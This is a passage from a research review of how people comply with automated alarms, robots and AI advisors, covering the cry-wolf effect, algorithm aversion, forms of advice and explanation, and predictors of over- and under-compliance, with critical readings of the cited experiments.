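Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to alarms as quickly as those with the perfect one. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid followed nearly as many true alarms but took four times as long to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first. Measuring only the share of true alarms that students followed would have hidden most of this effect.

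False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But during these silences they tracked the target significantly worse than students with the perfect aid did, which suggests they were still watching the gauge.

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. Frequent alerts may be distracting, or false alarms may be so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system. Students may also have checked the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm. If so, they distrusted the alarms rather than the absence of alarms, and tracking error is a poor measure of reliance. The slow responses count against this explanation, since students who had prepared should have been quicker.

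The experiment had only about eight students in each group, too few to settle the matter. Wiczorek and Meyer found a similar crossover when the risk was high. False-alarm-prone systems led people to re-check after both alarms and silence, while miss-prone systems led to frequent re-checking only after silence. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but people in their experiment had nothing to check. They could show distrust of the alarm's silence only by intervening without any evidence, so the experiment would have missed the kind of watching that Dixon and colleagues inferred. False alarms probably reduce both compliance and reliance when operators can look for themselves, in which case a compliance rate understates the damage.

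The students with no aid detected failures better than those with an aid that often gave false alarms. They also responded faster, averaging 0.82 seconds compared with 1.91. An advisor can therefore make operators worse at a task even if they have correctly learned to doubt it.

### The cry-wolf effect and response matching

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, after repeated false alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, in which 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. Most students responded at roughly the rate at which alarms were true, which is called probability matching. According to Manzey and colleagues, only about 10% responded to every alarm or to none.

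Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is usually a mistake. If 75% of alarms are true and an operator responds to a random 75% of them, the operator makes the right decision 62.5% of the time. Responding to every alarm would raise that to 75%.

Manzey and colleagues found that a group's average response rate can appear to match the percentage of true alarms even when many members' individual rates do not. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. They could not check the alarms, and they lost the same number of points for responding to a false alarm as for ignoring a true one. By the second half, the average response rate ranged from about 16% in the 10% group to nearly 100% in the 70% and 90% groups. But 35 of the 56 students were responding to almost every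 alarm or almost none. In the groups where half of the alarms or fewer were true, 16 students ignored nearly all of them, 3 responded to nearly all, and 16 were in between. An evaluator should therefore plot each operator's response rate before concluding that operators match.

The students who ignored nearly every alarm had good reason to. Ignoring alarms gives the most correct decisions when most alarms are false, operators can't check them, and ignoring a true alarm carries the same penalty as responding to a false one. It also left the students more time for their other task.

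In the second experiment, 80 different students could check an alarm, which took about 8 seconds away from the other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, most students checked most of them, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. In a third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds, and only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. In a fourth experiment, adding another task did make a difference.

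The students checked more alarms than the experiment's scoring justified. When 10% of alarms were true, checking one instead of ignoring it gained 0.4 points on average, but at the pace of the first experiment, 8 seconds of work on the other task earned more than 1 point. The students seem to have given more weight to missing a real problem than the scoring did, as real operators often should.

### Does the effect appear outside the laboratory?

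Air traffic controllers hear an automated alert when two aircraft are on course to get too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts from five control centres. They found that 47% of the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Five centres are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result fits the experiments in which people could check for themselves, as controllers can by looking at the radar.

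*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that most of the alerts it examined received no response and that many were very brief. But the controllers had often acted before the alert came, so a missing response did not necessarily mean they had ignored the alert. Counting only responses would have suggested a severe cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms lead operators to ignore later alerts.

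False-alarm rates from the field also need careful interpretation. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of conflict alerts in en route centres are a nuisance, based partly on how often and when controllers responded. Using that figure to explain why controllers respond so rarely would therefore be circular.

Evidence on tornado warnings is mixed. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). In the paper's four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. The actual ratio was also unrelated to what residents believed it to be, so they could hardly have adjusted their responses to it.

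An earlier study, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, suggests the opposite. It compared tornado casualties in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios. It found significantly more deaths and injuries where the recent local ratio was higher, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Neither study observed what people did when a warning came. Surveys rely on self-reports, and casualties also depend on how well people can shelter. The cry-wolf effect is well established in laboratory studies where people cannot check the alarms, but it may not hold elsewhere.

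### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies that tested this. In the first, 361 people forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some first saw feedback on 15 students that showed how accurate a statistical model was, how accurate their own forecasts were, or both. Others saw no feedback. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students would determine their cash bonus.

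People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Confidence in the model averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale among people who had seen only the model's results and 3.04 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

Participants saw a series of forecasts, most of them poor, so the experiment does not show the effect of a single mistake. The model missed a student's true percentile by 23 points on average, and the participants missed by 27. Guessing the 50th percentile every time would miss by about 25. It was reasonable for participants to lose confidence in the model, but they kept too much confidence in their own forecasts.

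In another task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, the model made about half as much error as people did. Seeing both sets of results still made people less likely to choose the model, but judging by the test statistics, the effect was less than half as strong as in the first study. The weaker effect suggests that people give a model some credit for accuracy, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

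Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave people identical advice and varied only whether it appeared to come from an algorithm or from other people. When 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, the weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. The corresponding values were 0.37 and 0.21 for predictions about the music charts, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of romantic attraction. When the researchers asked 119 academics to predict the last result, the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

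The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had not seen the model's results also chose it more often than the human alternative. People therefore seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it once they see errors.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with other people, while most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could choose their own judgement instead. The preference for algorithms weakened when Logg and colleagues offered that choice. Professional forecasters also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did. But preferring one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation, because in one of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people chose between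 the model and a stranger, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it.

Both findings apply only loosely to an operator who receives one recommendation at a time. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to let the algorithm make all the forecasts or none, which is closer to delegation than to compliance. The same researchers later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. An operator who can refuse individual recommendations has more control than someone who can only make slight changes, and may have less reason to stop using the advisor altogether.

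### Early errors, late errors and apologies

A robot's first mistakes can have a lasting effect on trust. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, describe work by Xu and Howard in which trust stayed high if a robot began well and stayed low if it began badly. They also cite Desai and colleagues, who found that trust fell more sharply when a reliable robot started to fail than when a robot had failed all along.

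These results are compatible, because someone who already expects little has less trust to lose. Trust can fall a long way after a good start and still end up higher than it would after a bad one. An evaluator who reports only the size of the drop could wrongly conclude that it is better for a robot to perform badly from the start. Evaluators should therefore vary the timing of planned errors between participants and report compliance before and after each error.

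Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tried to repair people's trust in a robot after it failed. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered or counted bricks. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust dropped sharply after the failure, and the researchers report a subsequent recovery of 44% in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

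These figures come from a questionnaire, though the researchers also asked whether people would give the robot the task again. Answers about the robot's communication recovered most, while answers about its competence recovered only partly. This makes sense, because an apology is no evidence that the robot will count correctly next time. If people follow a robot more after it apologizes but it is no more reliable, the apology has probably increased over-compliance.

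### The attentive robot dog

Manor and colleagues' own experiment shows how an advisor's manner can offset its mistakes. Eighty students each searched a 30 by 30 m outdoor area with a robot dog for cubes whose symbols would help them decipher a code. The student and the dog took turns searching, and a hidden researcher controlled the dog.

The experiment varied the dog's competence and attentiveness separately. A competent dog found useful cubes, while an incompetent one found only one useful cube and otherwise found nothing or led the student to a useless cube. An attentive dog followed the student around, danced when the student found a useful cube and hung its head when the cube was useless. An inattentive dog waited at a distance and did not react.

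The students then solved nine visual puzzles, each with four possible answers. Before the student answered each one, the dog stood next to the answer it recommended. The dog was right on the first three puzzles, which were easy, and wrong on five of the harder ones. The researchers measured behaviour by counting how often students gave the same wrong answer as the dog, and measured stated trust with a questionnaire and interviews.

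| | Competent, attentive | Competent, inattentive | Incompetent, attentive | Incompetent, inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed high trust in interviews | 72% | 68% | 68% | 30% |

The questionnaire results were similar. Attentiveness made a large difference if the dog had been incompetent but little difference if it had been competent (*p* < 0.001 for the interaction). Behaviour followed the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. The interaction had a *p*-value of 0.035, and the comparison between the two incompetent dogs was right at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

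In Manor and colleagues' study, students who had watched the robot dog fail later copied more of its wrong answers if it had been friendly. This is a safety concern, though the researchers present attentiveness as a way to preserve trust while a robot is still learning. The study did not test whether the students also followed more good advice, because the dog's correct recommendations were mostly on puzzles they could easily solve alone.

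The study also had no group that solved the puzzles without the dog. With four answers to choose from, a student who guessed would match the dog a quarter of the time, and more often if its wrong answers were tempting. Some of the apparent copying may therefore not be over-compliance, but the comparison between groups should still hold, since all of them had the same puzzles. It is also unclear how much students should have inferred from the search about the dog's skill at the puzzles, since a dog that is bad at finding cubes might still be good at recognising patterns.

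### Advisors that are rarely wrong

The advisors in most of these experiments made mistakes often, and participants had feedback or could check the advice. An AI advisor that is nearly always right, and convincing when it is wrong, gives operators much less to learn from. If 99% of its recommendations are correct and errors are independent, an operator who receives 100 of them has a 37% chance of never encountering a mistake, and may not recognise one that does occur.

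In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students who could check alarms made the right decision 98% of the time when 10% of alarms were true. When 90% were true, they checked far less and were right 87% of the time, slightly worse than if they had followed every alarm. Those errors were easy to catch, because a check always revealed whether the alarm was true. Checking may not help much if an advisor's explanation makes a wrong answer look right. Even the expert quiz teams that Gor and colleagues studied sometimes gave up a right answer for an AI teammate's wrong one.

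Rare errors are also hard to study. At 99% reliability, an evaluator would need about 2,000 recommendations to observe responses to 20 wrong ones. Planting extra errors is quicker, but operators who notice them will start to treat the advisor as less reliable. A better design gives each of many operators a long run of correct advice and then a single planted error, so that no operator has already learned from an earlier planted one. If 20 of 100 operators follow the wrong recommendation, the over-compliance rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

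## How the form of the advice affects compliance

Two advisors that are right equally often can get different compliance rates because people also respond to how advice is presented. A designer can word the advice as a command or as information, include or omit an explanation, and deliver the advice through a screen or a robot. Any of these choices could help people tell good advice from bad, or could make them follow more advice regardless of its quality.

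### Commands and information

A drone could tell a searcher to go to the library, or it could report uncleared rubble on the right side of the building. *Communication Styles in Human-AI Teams Tasked with Urban Search and Rescue Missions* (Amresh, Cooke and Fouse, 2023) compared these two styles in the video game Minecraft. Fifty-four people, in 18 teams of three, searched a collapsed office building for victims in 15-minute missions. A researcher posing as an AI advisor sent them text messages about which roles to take, where to go and what to aim for. Some messages were commands ("explicit guidance"), while others only described the situation, for instance that more of the map needed exploring ("information-shaping guidance").

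Two coders judged each response from video and transcripts. They counted any attempt to follow the advice as adherence, because participants sometimes set off as advised and then had to change their plans. The coders also noted when participants did not follow the advice and when it started a team discussion.

Amresh and colleagues found that teams followed guidance more when it gave information than when it gave commands. They do not report the two rates, but their test statistic for 138 pieces of guidance corresponds to a moderate association, about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that participants may not have trusted the advisor enough to take orders from it, but may have accepted that it knew the state of the map. Most participants had also played Minecraft before and may have preferred their own judgement to instructions.

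A simpler explanation is that searchers' actions are more easily counted as following information. A message about the library refers to one place, but almost anything a searcher does could count as exploring more of the map. A message to explore more names no target, so an evaluator also cannot use progress or directness to check whether the searcher followed it. The study also had no baseline.

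*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment without this scoring problem, and its result suggests the opposite. 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. According to MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, one group received no advice, and the other four received advice from a biased or an unbiased model, worded either as a recommendation or as a description.

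Without advice, people's decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased model recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the model only flagged cases descriptively, their decisions stayed unbiased. Descriptive advice therefore influenced people less than recommendations did. This experiment is better evidence than the Minecraft result because each participant had the same two options and the researchers had a baseline. But descriptive advice did well here because people's own decisions were better than the model's. If an advisor has information the operator lacks, the weaker influence of descriptive advice could mean more under-compliance.

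### Sending advice or waiting for a request

In a second Minecraft study, Amresh and colleagues replaced the researcher with a rule-based program. Four teams of three played 24 games each over four weeks. In half of the games, the program pushed advice to players whenever the state of the game triggered a rule, such as when a medic had saved nobody for 30 seconds. In the other half, players had to pull advice from it by asking.

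Players received an average of 26.4 messages per game with push and 6.8 with pull. The proportion they followed did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.22), and neither did the number of victims they saved (*p* = 0.59). The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that participants "seem to respond more to push over pull", which is true of the number of messages followed but not of the compliance rate. For example, if players followed half of the messages in both conditions, they would follow about 13 per game with push and 3 with pull.

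The test statistic suggests that the proportion was slightly higher with push, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Four teams are also too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

The compliance rate was not higher with pull, although people who ask for advice presumably want it. Some of the pushed messages contained no new request, such as one congratulating a player on breaking through rubble and another praising a team for already having a medic. Evaluators should exclude such messages from the compliance rate because nobody can refuse them. Players may also have lost interest in advice. About halfway through the study, several teams refused to change a strategy they considered good enough.

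### Arrows and a probability map

In *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness*, Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022) gave the same 19 people commands, information and then both. The participants wore augmented-reality headsets and searched a 9-by-5 grid of virtual boxes for four mines. On each turn, they could move one square or open the box they were standing on, which defused any mine inside. A mine went off if they moved on without defusing it. A virtual drone flew over three squares per turn with a sensor that missed 1% of mines and gave a false positive on 10% of empty squares.

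The software keeps a map of the chance that each square hides a mine and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reading. If all squares start equally likely to hide a mine, each has a 9% chance. One positive reading raises this to 49%. A second positive reading would raise it to 91%, while a negative one would cut it to 1%. The software sends the drone towards squares with a chance near 50%, where another reading removes the most uncertainty.

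It then uses the map to plan a route for the person. If *p* is the chance of a mine in the person's current square, *p*′ is the chance in the next square and *β* is a weight set by the designers, the expected immediate rewards are:

- moving on: *p*′ − *βp* − cost of a turn
- defusing: *βp* − cost of a turn

Moving towards a likely mine earns a reward, and leaving one behind incurs a penalty. With *β* set to 1 and a 50% chance of a mine in the next square, defusing has the higher immediate reward when *p* exceeds 25%. The software also accounts for later rewards and recommends a sequence of moves up to the next box to open.

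In one round, participants saw this sequence as arrows on the floor. In another, they saw the probability map as a pattern of colours, with no recommendation. In the last, they saw both.

| | Arrows | Probability map | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 253 s | 297 s | 237 s |
| Time per move | 8.6 s | 10.4 s | 8.7 s |
| Moves that matched the recommendation | 83% | – | 78% |
| Average trust rank (3 = most trusted) | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.52 |

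Participants finished significantly faster with the map and arrows together than with the map alone. However, everyone used the two together last, after two rounds of practice, which could explain the difference. The order of the map-only and arrows-only rounds varied, so the comparison between those two is fairer. Participants took less time per move with the arrows than with the map, but the difference in total time was not significant.

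People trusted the display with only arrows least, but they followed the arrows at least as often as when they had other information. Compliance was 5 percentage points higher with arrows alone, a difference that could be chance. Leaving out decisions to open a box widens the gap to 7 points, which is nearly significant. One participant felt "forced to follow it always" because the arrows came with no other information. Similarly, some people in Weerawardhana and colleagues' study said they would follow a robot in a fire because they had no other option.

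When participants had only the arrows, those who complied more needed fewer moves (correlation −0.49). When they also had the map, there was no significant relationship (−0.11), which the researchers take as a sign that better-informed people can safely depart from the advice. That is plausible, but the study had too few participants to show clearly that the two correlations differ. Many of the departures were extra caution, with participants opening boxes the software had classified as safe.

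Participants particularly disliked it when the arrows suddenly reversed. A reversal can be correct, since a single negative reading can make a promising square very unlikely, but someone who sees only the arrows cannot know this.

### When to justify a recommendation

In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues argue that an advisor that never justifies its recommendations loses trust when they are surprising, and that people stop paying attention to one that always does. Their software therefore justifies a recommendation only when the expected benefit outweighs the disruption.

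The software estimates the benefit from how its own plan differs from the plan it attributes to the person, in expected reward and in route. The route difference is a sum over every square that lies on one route but not the other, and nearby squares count for more. With a discount factor of 0.8, for example, a square 1 step away adds 0.8, and one 10 steps away adds 0.11. The software calculates three scores, one from each difference and one from a weighted combination of the two, and uses the largest.

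The software cannot observe people's plans, so it assumes that they intend to follow the last recommendation they received. This assumption works for someone who has been complying, but fails for someone who rejected that recommendation and is already heading elsewhere.

To test the timing, the researchers showed ten graduate students in robotics and human–computer interaction videos of a treasure-hunting game. The students rated how useful a justification would be at each point where one could appear, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.34 for justifications on every turn, 2.74 for one every four turns, and 4.16 for the same number at moments the software chose. These ratings support the software's choice of moments, but the students only watched the game, so the ratings do not show that good timing changes what players do.

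### Which justifications raise compliance

Luebbers and colleagues tested two kinds of justification in an online experiment with 91 people. Players had 60 turns to find treasure in a maze and earned 5 cents for each treasure, while drones with imperfect sensors searched the maze and recommended where to dig. When the software determined that a change of route needed justifying, some players saw a policy-based justification, which showed what they could expect from the change, such as how many treasures the new and old routes were expected to yield. Others saw an environment-based justification, which showed how the chances of finding treasure at the two locations had changed. A control group received the same kind of recommendations with no justification.

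| | Expected results | Changed probabilities | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all turns | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Compliance, turns that called for a justification | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Time per move on those turns | 1.7 s | 2.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Players who saw expected results complied significantly more overall than either of the other groups and found more treasure. Those who saw probabilities did not comply significantly more than players who saw no justification. They did trust the drones more than players who saw expected results did, so the form that produced more compliance produced less trust, as with the arrows.

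It is less clear that the justifications themselves persuaded people. On the turns when they appeared, compliance was 7 points higher with expected results than in the control group, but the difference was not significant. The gap was larger over the whole game, so the justifications may have made players more willing to follow advice in general. Players spent only 1.7 seconds on the turns with justifications, too little time to read a sentence of about 20 words, so they may have compared the two numbers and ignored the rest.

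The drones were good at the task, and players who followed their advice more often found more treasure (the correlation was 0.77). Any message that raised compliance would therefore have helped, so the extra treasure doesn't show that players judged the advice more accurately.

Luebbers and colleagues warn that players would probably have done much worse if the drones' advice had been poor but equally persuasive. They recommend showing expected results when the robot is much better than the person at the task, and probabilities when it is not. They also describe an interface that switches between the two according to the drone's confidence in each area. This would be safe only if that confidence were accurate, because an overconfident drone would use its most persuasive justification for some of its worst advice.

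### Explanations for wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a car-pricing experiment with 240 participants, which shows that information about an advisor's reasoning can persuade people without helping them. The AI system combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications. Some participants saw both assessments as well as the final advice. Seeing the assessments made people follow the advice more when the two agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed.

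The researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether its parts agreed or disagreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Outside the experiment, agreement often would be evidence, since disagreement between parts of a system tends to go with less accurate predictions. Participants may have applied a sensible rule where it did not work. Their lack of response to disagreement is harder to excuse this way, because the same rule should have made them more cautious.

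*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also summarises earlier evidence that explanations lead people to accept advice more often, whether it is correct or incorrect. One meta-analysis found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations helped no more than showing the AI's prediction alone. A likely reason, described in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), is that people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation without checking its accuracy or logic.

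Explanations seem to work better when people can check them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources with a language model's answers reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased reliance on correct ones, though the researchers presume that broken links or worthless sources would not help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a study in which contradictions within an explanation also reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. Showing a searcher the heat image behind a drone's recommendation might therefore work better than adding a confident sentence about it, if the searcher has time to look at the image and can interpret it.

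*Adjust for Trust* proposes giving supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low, in the hope of reducing under-compliance without raising over-compliance as much. But trust may be low because the advisor has just made several mistakes, and an explanation could then lead the person to drop a justified doubt.

### Requests for a favour

Studies of a robot's appearance often measure whether people do the robot a favour. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) used a robot that looked like a small service table. Forty-four students finished a computer task, heard that the experiment was over and waited for their course credit. The robot then rolled in with a tablet that invited them to answer 300 questions voluntarily. The robot was 95 cm tall for half of the students and 132 cm for the other half.

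Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short robot and 80.6 for the tall one, a difference at the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.05). Height seems to have affected how long students continued more than whether they started, since 17 of 22 picked up the tablet with the short robot and 15 of 22 with the tall one. Students also reported more discomfort with the tall robot. Faber and colleagues suggest the short robot may have been more persuasive because people found it cute.

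This fits Boos and colleagues' definition of compliance, since the students were free to refuse. But a request for a favour can't be correct or incorrect in the way that safety advice can, so over-compliance and under-compliance have no meaning here. A student who fills in a questionnaire also gives up time for someone else's benefit, whereas a searcher who follows a good warning benefits directly. The result therefore gives little reason to build shorter rescue robots. In a more relevant study, cited by Faber and colleagues, Moshkina found that people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when the robot showed signs of nervousness and fear.

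### Human-likeness and authority

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) describes two experiments on prompts that fall between asking a favour and giving advice. Participants practised finding military vehicles in radar images until they felt ready for a test. The first four times they asked to move on, a coach urged them to continue, using prompts based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The coach was a person, a small humanoid robot called Nao, a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner or, in the second experiment, a humanoid robot about 6 feet tall called Baxter. The table shows how much longer people practised after first asking to move on.

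| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 air force cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.5 min | 27.6 min |
| Nao | 9.6 min | 8.8 min |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 min | 11.4 min |
| Baxter | – | 7.8 min |

People continued for more than twice as long for a human coach as for any of the robots. The differences between robots were not significant, so a humanoid shape and a large body gave them no detectable extra authority. But the cadet groups had only 20 to 27 people each, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. All the robots also had the same synthetic voice, and each experiment used only one human coach, who may have been unusually persuasive or hard to refuse.

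Half of the civilians had a coach in the room, and half saw the coach on live video. Those with a coach in the room continued for 15.6 minutes on average, compared with 11.7 for the video group, but this difference was only borderline significant.

The experiments are useful for measuring compliance because people heard the first prompt only after asking to stop, so the researchers knew that the request went against what they wanted. It is doubtful, though, that the coach gave good advice. The screen showed invented scores that put participants just above the pass mark, and several people complained afterwards that the coach's feedback had not helped them learn. Those who ignored the robot may have been making a reasonable decision.

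### Robots and computers that give advice

In a training task described in *Let people fail!* (2024), participants chose an action before they saw an advisor's suggestion. When the advisor justified its suggestions with explanations adapted to the situation, a humanoid robot was more persuasive than a computer (average scores of 65 and 47, *p* = 0.038). A fair comparison of the two also has to test how people respond to bad advice.

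Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, compared recommendations from a robot and a computer in a study of 24 doctors and nurses. Each participant played a simulation of a hospital labour ward four times, assigning each patient a nurse and a room. A Nao robot gave recommendations in two of the sessions and a computer in the other two, with the same synthetic voice and on-screen text. The robot and the computer each gave good recommendations in one session and poor ones in the other.

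| | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 176 of 203 (86.7%) |
| Poor recommendations accepted | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |
| All recommendations accepted | 51.9% | 47.2% |
| *d′* | 2.44 | 2.40 |

The 90% compliance rate in the paper's abstract covers only the robot's good recommendations. The clinicians accepted about half of all its recommendations, which was appropriate because about half were poor. They distinguished good advice from bad about equally well with either advisor (the values of *d′* were nearly identical).

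Two features of the recommendations made it easier to accept the good ones and reject the poor ones. The software had learned from more than 3,000 decisions by other nurses in the same simulation, so a good recommendation was often what an experienced nurse would have done anyway. Without a baseline of what participants would have chosen on their own, it is unclear how many of the 188 acceptances were due to the advice. Some of the poor recommendations were impossible to carry out, such as putting a new patient in an occupied room, so their low acceptance is weak evidence of how clinicians would respond to a subtle mistake.

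Gombolay and colleagues also conclude that people adjusted better to a change in the quality of advice when it came from the robot. Clinicians wrongly accepted 6.7% of the computer's poor recommendations in the second session, before any change in quality, and 17.6% in the third, after a session of good advice. The researchers found no significant rise for the robot. But the rates in the third session were almost the same, with clinicians wrongly accepting 9 of the computer's 51 poor recommendations and 7 of the robot's 49. The increase for the computer is also significant only in a one-sided test.

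The quality of the advice affected the clinicians' trust far more than whether it came from a robot or a computer. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in good advisors at 5.2 on average and in poor ones at 3.2, while the robot and the computer both averaged 4.2. They found the robot more sociable and more like a potential friend, but this did not noticeably change which recommendations they accepted.

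The researchers later took the robot to a real labour ward, where it read patient information from a whiteboard and answered spoken questions. Over three hours, three members of staff asked it ten questions, and three of the questions failed because of background noise. The trial showed that the system could work on a ward, but it was too small to measure whether staff would follow the robot's advice.

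## How the operator and the situation affect compliance

How people respond to the same advice can vary from person to person and with how busy they are. An evaluator who could predict these differences would know which operators to train and when to expect problems. Researchers often try to predict them with a trust questionnaire filled in beforehand.

### Questionnaires and early behaviour as predictors

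*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalyses three experiments to compare how well a popular questionnaire and people's first few decisions predict compliance. In each experiment, a person and a simulated robot checked buildings for threats. The robot went in first, took readings with imperfect sensors and advised the person whether to wear protective gear. The gear always worked but took a little time to put on. Anyone who met a threat without it "died" and lost much more time.

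Participants first completed the Disposition to Trust Inventory, which has 12 statements such as "Most people are honest in their dealings with others." The table shows how well their answers and their first decision predicted how often they followed the robot afterwards, after adjusting for which version of the experiment they were in.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
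| Participants | 198 online workers | 53 military cadets | 148 online workers |
| Buildings | 24 | 120 | 45 |
| Robot | Always right, or right 80% of the time | A different robot for every 15 buildings | The same five mistakes for everyone |
| Later compliance if the person followed the first recommendation | +8.6 points | +4.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Later compliance for each extra point on the questionnaire | +0.7 points (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) | −5.2 points |

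People's first decision about whether to follow the robot predicted their later compliance in all three experiments. The questionnaire predicted compliance only in the third, and in the opposite direction from the one expected. In that experiment, the decision just after the robot's first mistake was a better predictor than the first decision. People who followed the robot at that point later followed 19 percentage points more of its advice than people who did not.

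A first decision probably predicts better than the questionnaire because it is a sample of the behaviour being predicted. It reflects how someone weighs delay against danger, how well they have understood the task, and whether they trust the robot. The questionnaire asks about people in general. It was designed for online shopping and tested against what people said they would do rather than what they did.

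Early behaviour is still a limited guide to later compliance. In the first experiment, the robot's reliability and explanations accounted for 42% of the variation in later compliance, and adding the first decision raised this only to 45%. The cadets' compliance with their first robot, over 15 buildings, did not predict their compliance with the next seven robots. It would be strange for one decision to predict compliance better than 15, so the cadets' first-decision result may be a fluke. Gurney and colleagues note that past behaviour predicts future behaviour best over a short period and in similar circumstances, and the cadets kept changing robots.

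The negative result in the third experiment is hard to explain, and it is unlikely to be chance alone because the estimate is well outside the range consistent with the first experiment. The questionnaire did not predict the first decision in any of the experiments, so the trusting participants must have become less compliant as the third experiment went on. They may have felt more let down by the robot's mistakes, but the researchers did not test this.

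The robots in these experiments were usually right, so the results do not show whether early behaviour can predict who will follow bad advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that it can. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens using a set of rules and advice from an AI system, which recommended a wrong or second-best medicine 40% of the time. The researchers split them into two equal groups by how often they gave the system's answer when it was not the best one. Judging from the test statistics, about two-thirds of people were in the same group in both halves of a 20-minute session, compared with the half expected by chance.

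In another of their experiments, people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Over-compliance in the first block predicted over-compliance in later blocks only if the first block had a timer. A trial run is therefore likely to predict over-compliance better if it includes some wrong recommendations and has the same time limits as the real task.

### When experts discount advice

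Experts have more reason than novices to reject advice, because their own judgement is more likely to be right. Logg and colleagues' professional forecasters discounted an algorithm's advice more than lay people did, but experts do not always give advice little weight. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Without time pressure, they gave the advice a weight of 0.49, about the same as the average for high-quality advisors in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis.

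The experts' final estimates were closer to the system's when its advice had matched their original estimate, even if that estimate was wrong, and the experts also became more confident. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But some of the pattern could appear without bias, because an expert who ignored the advice and repeated the original estimate would also end up close to any advice that matched it.

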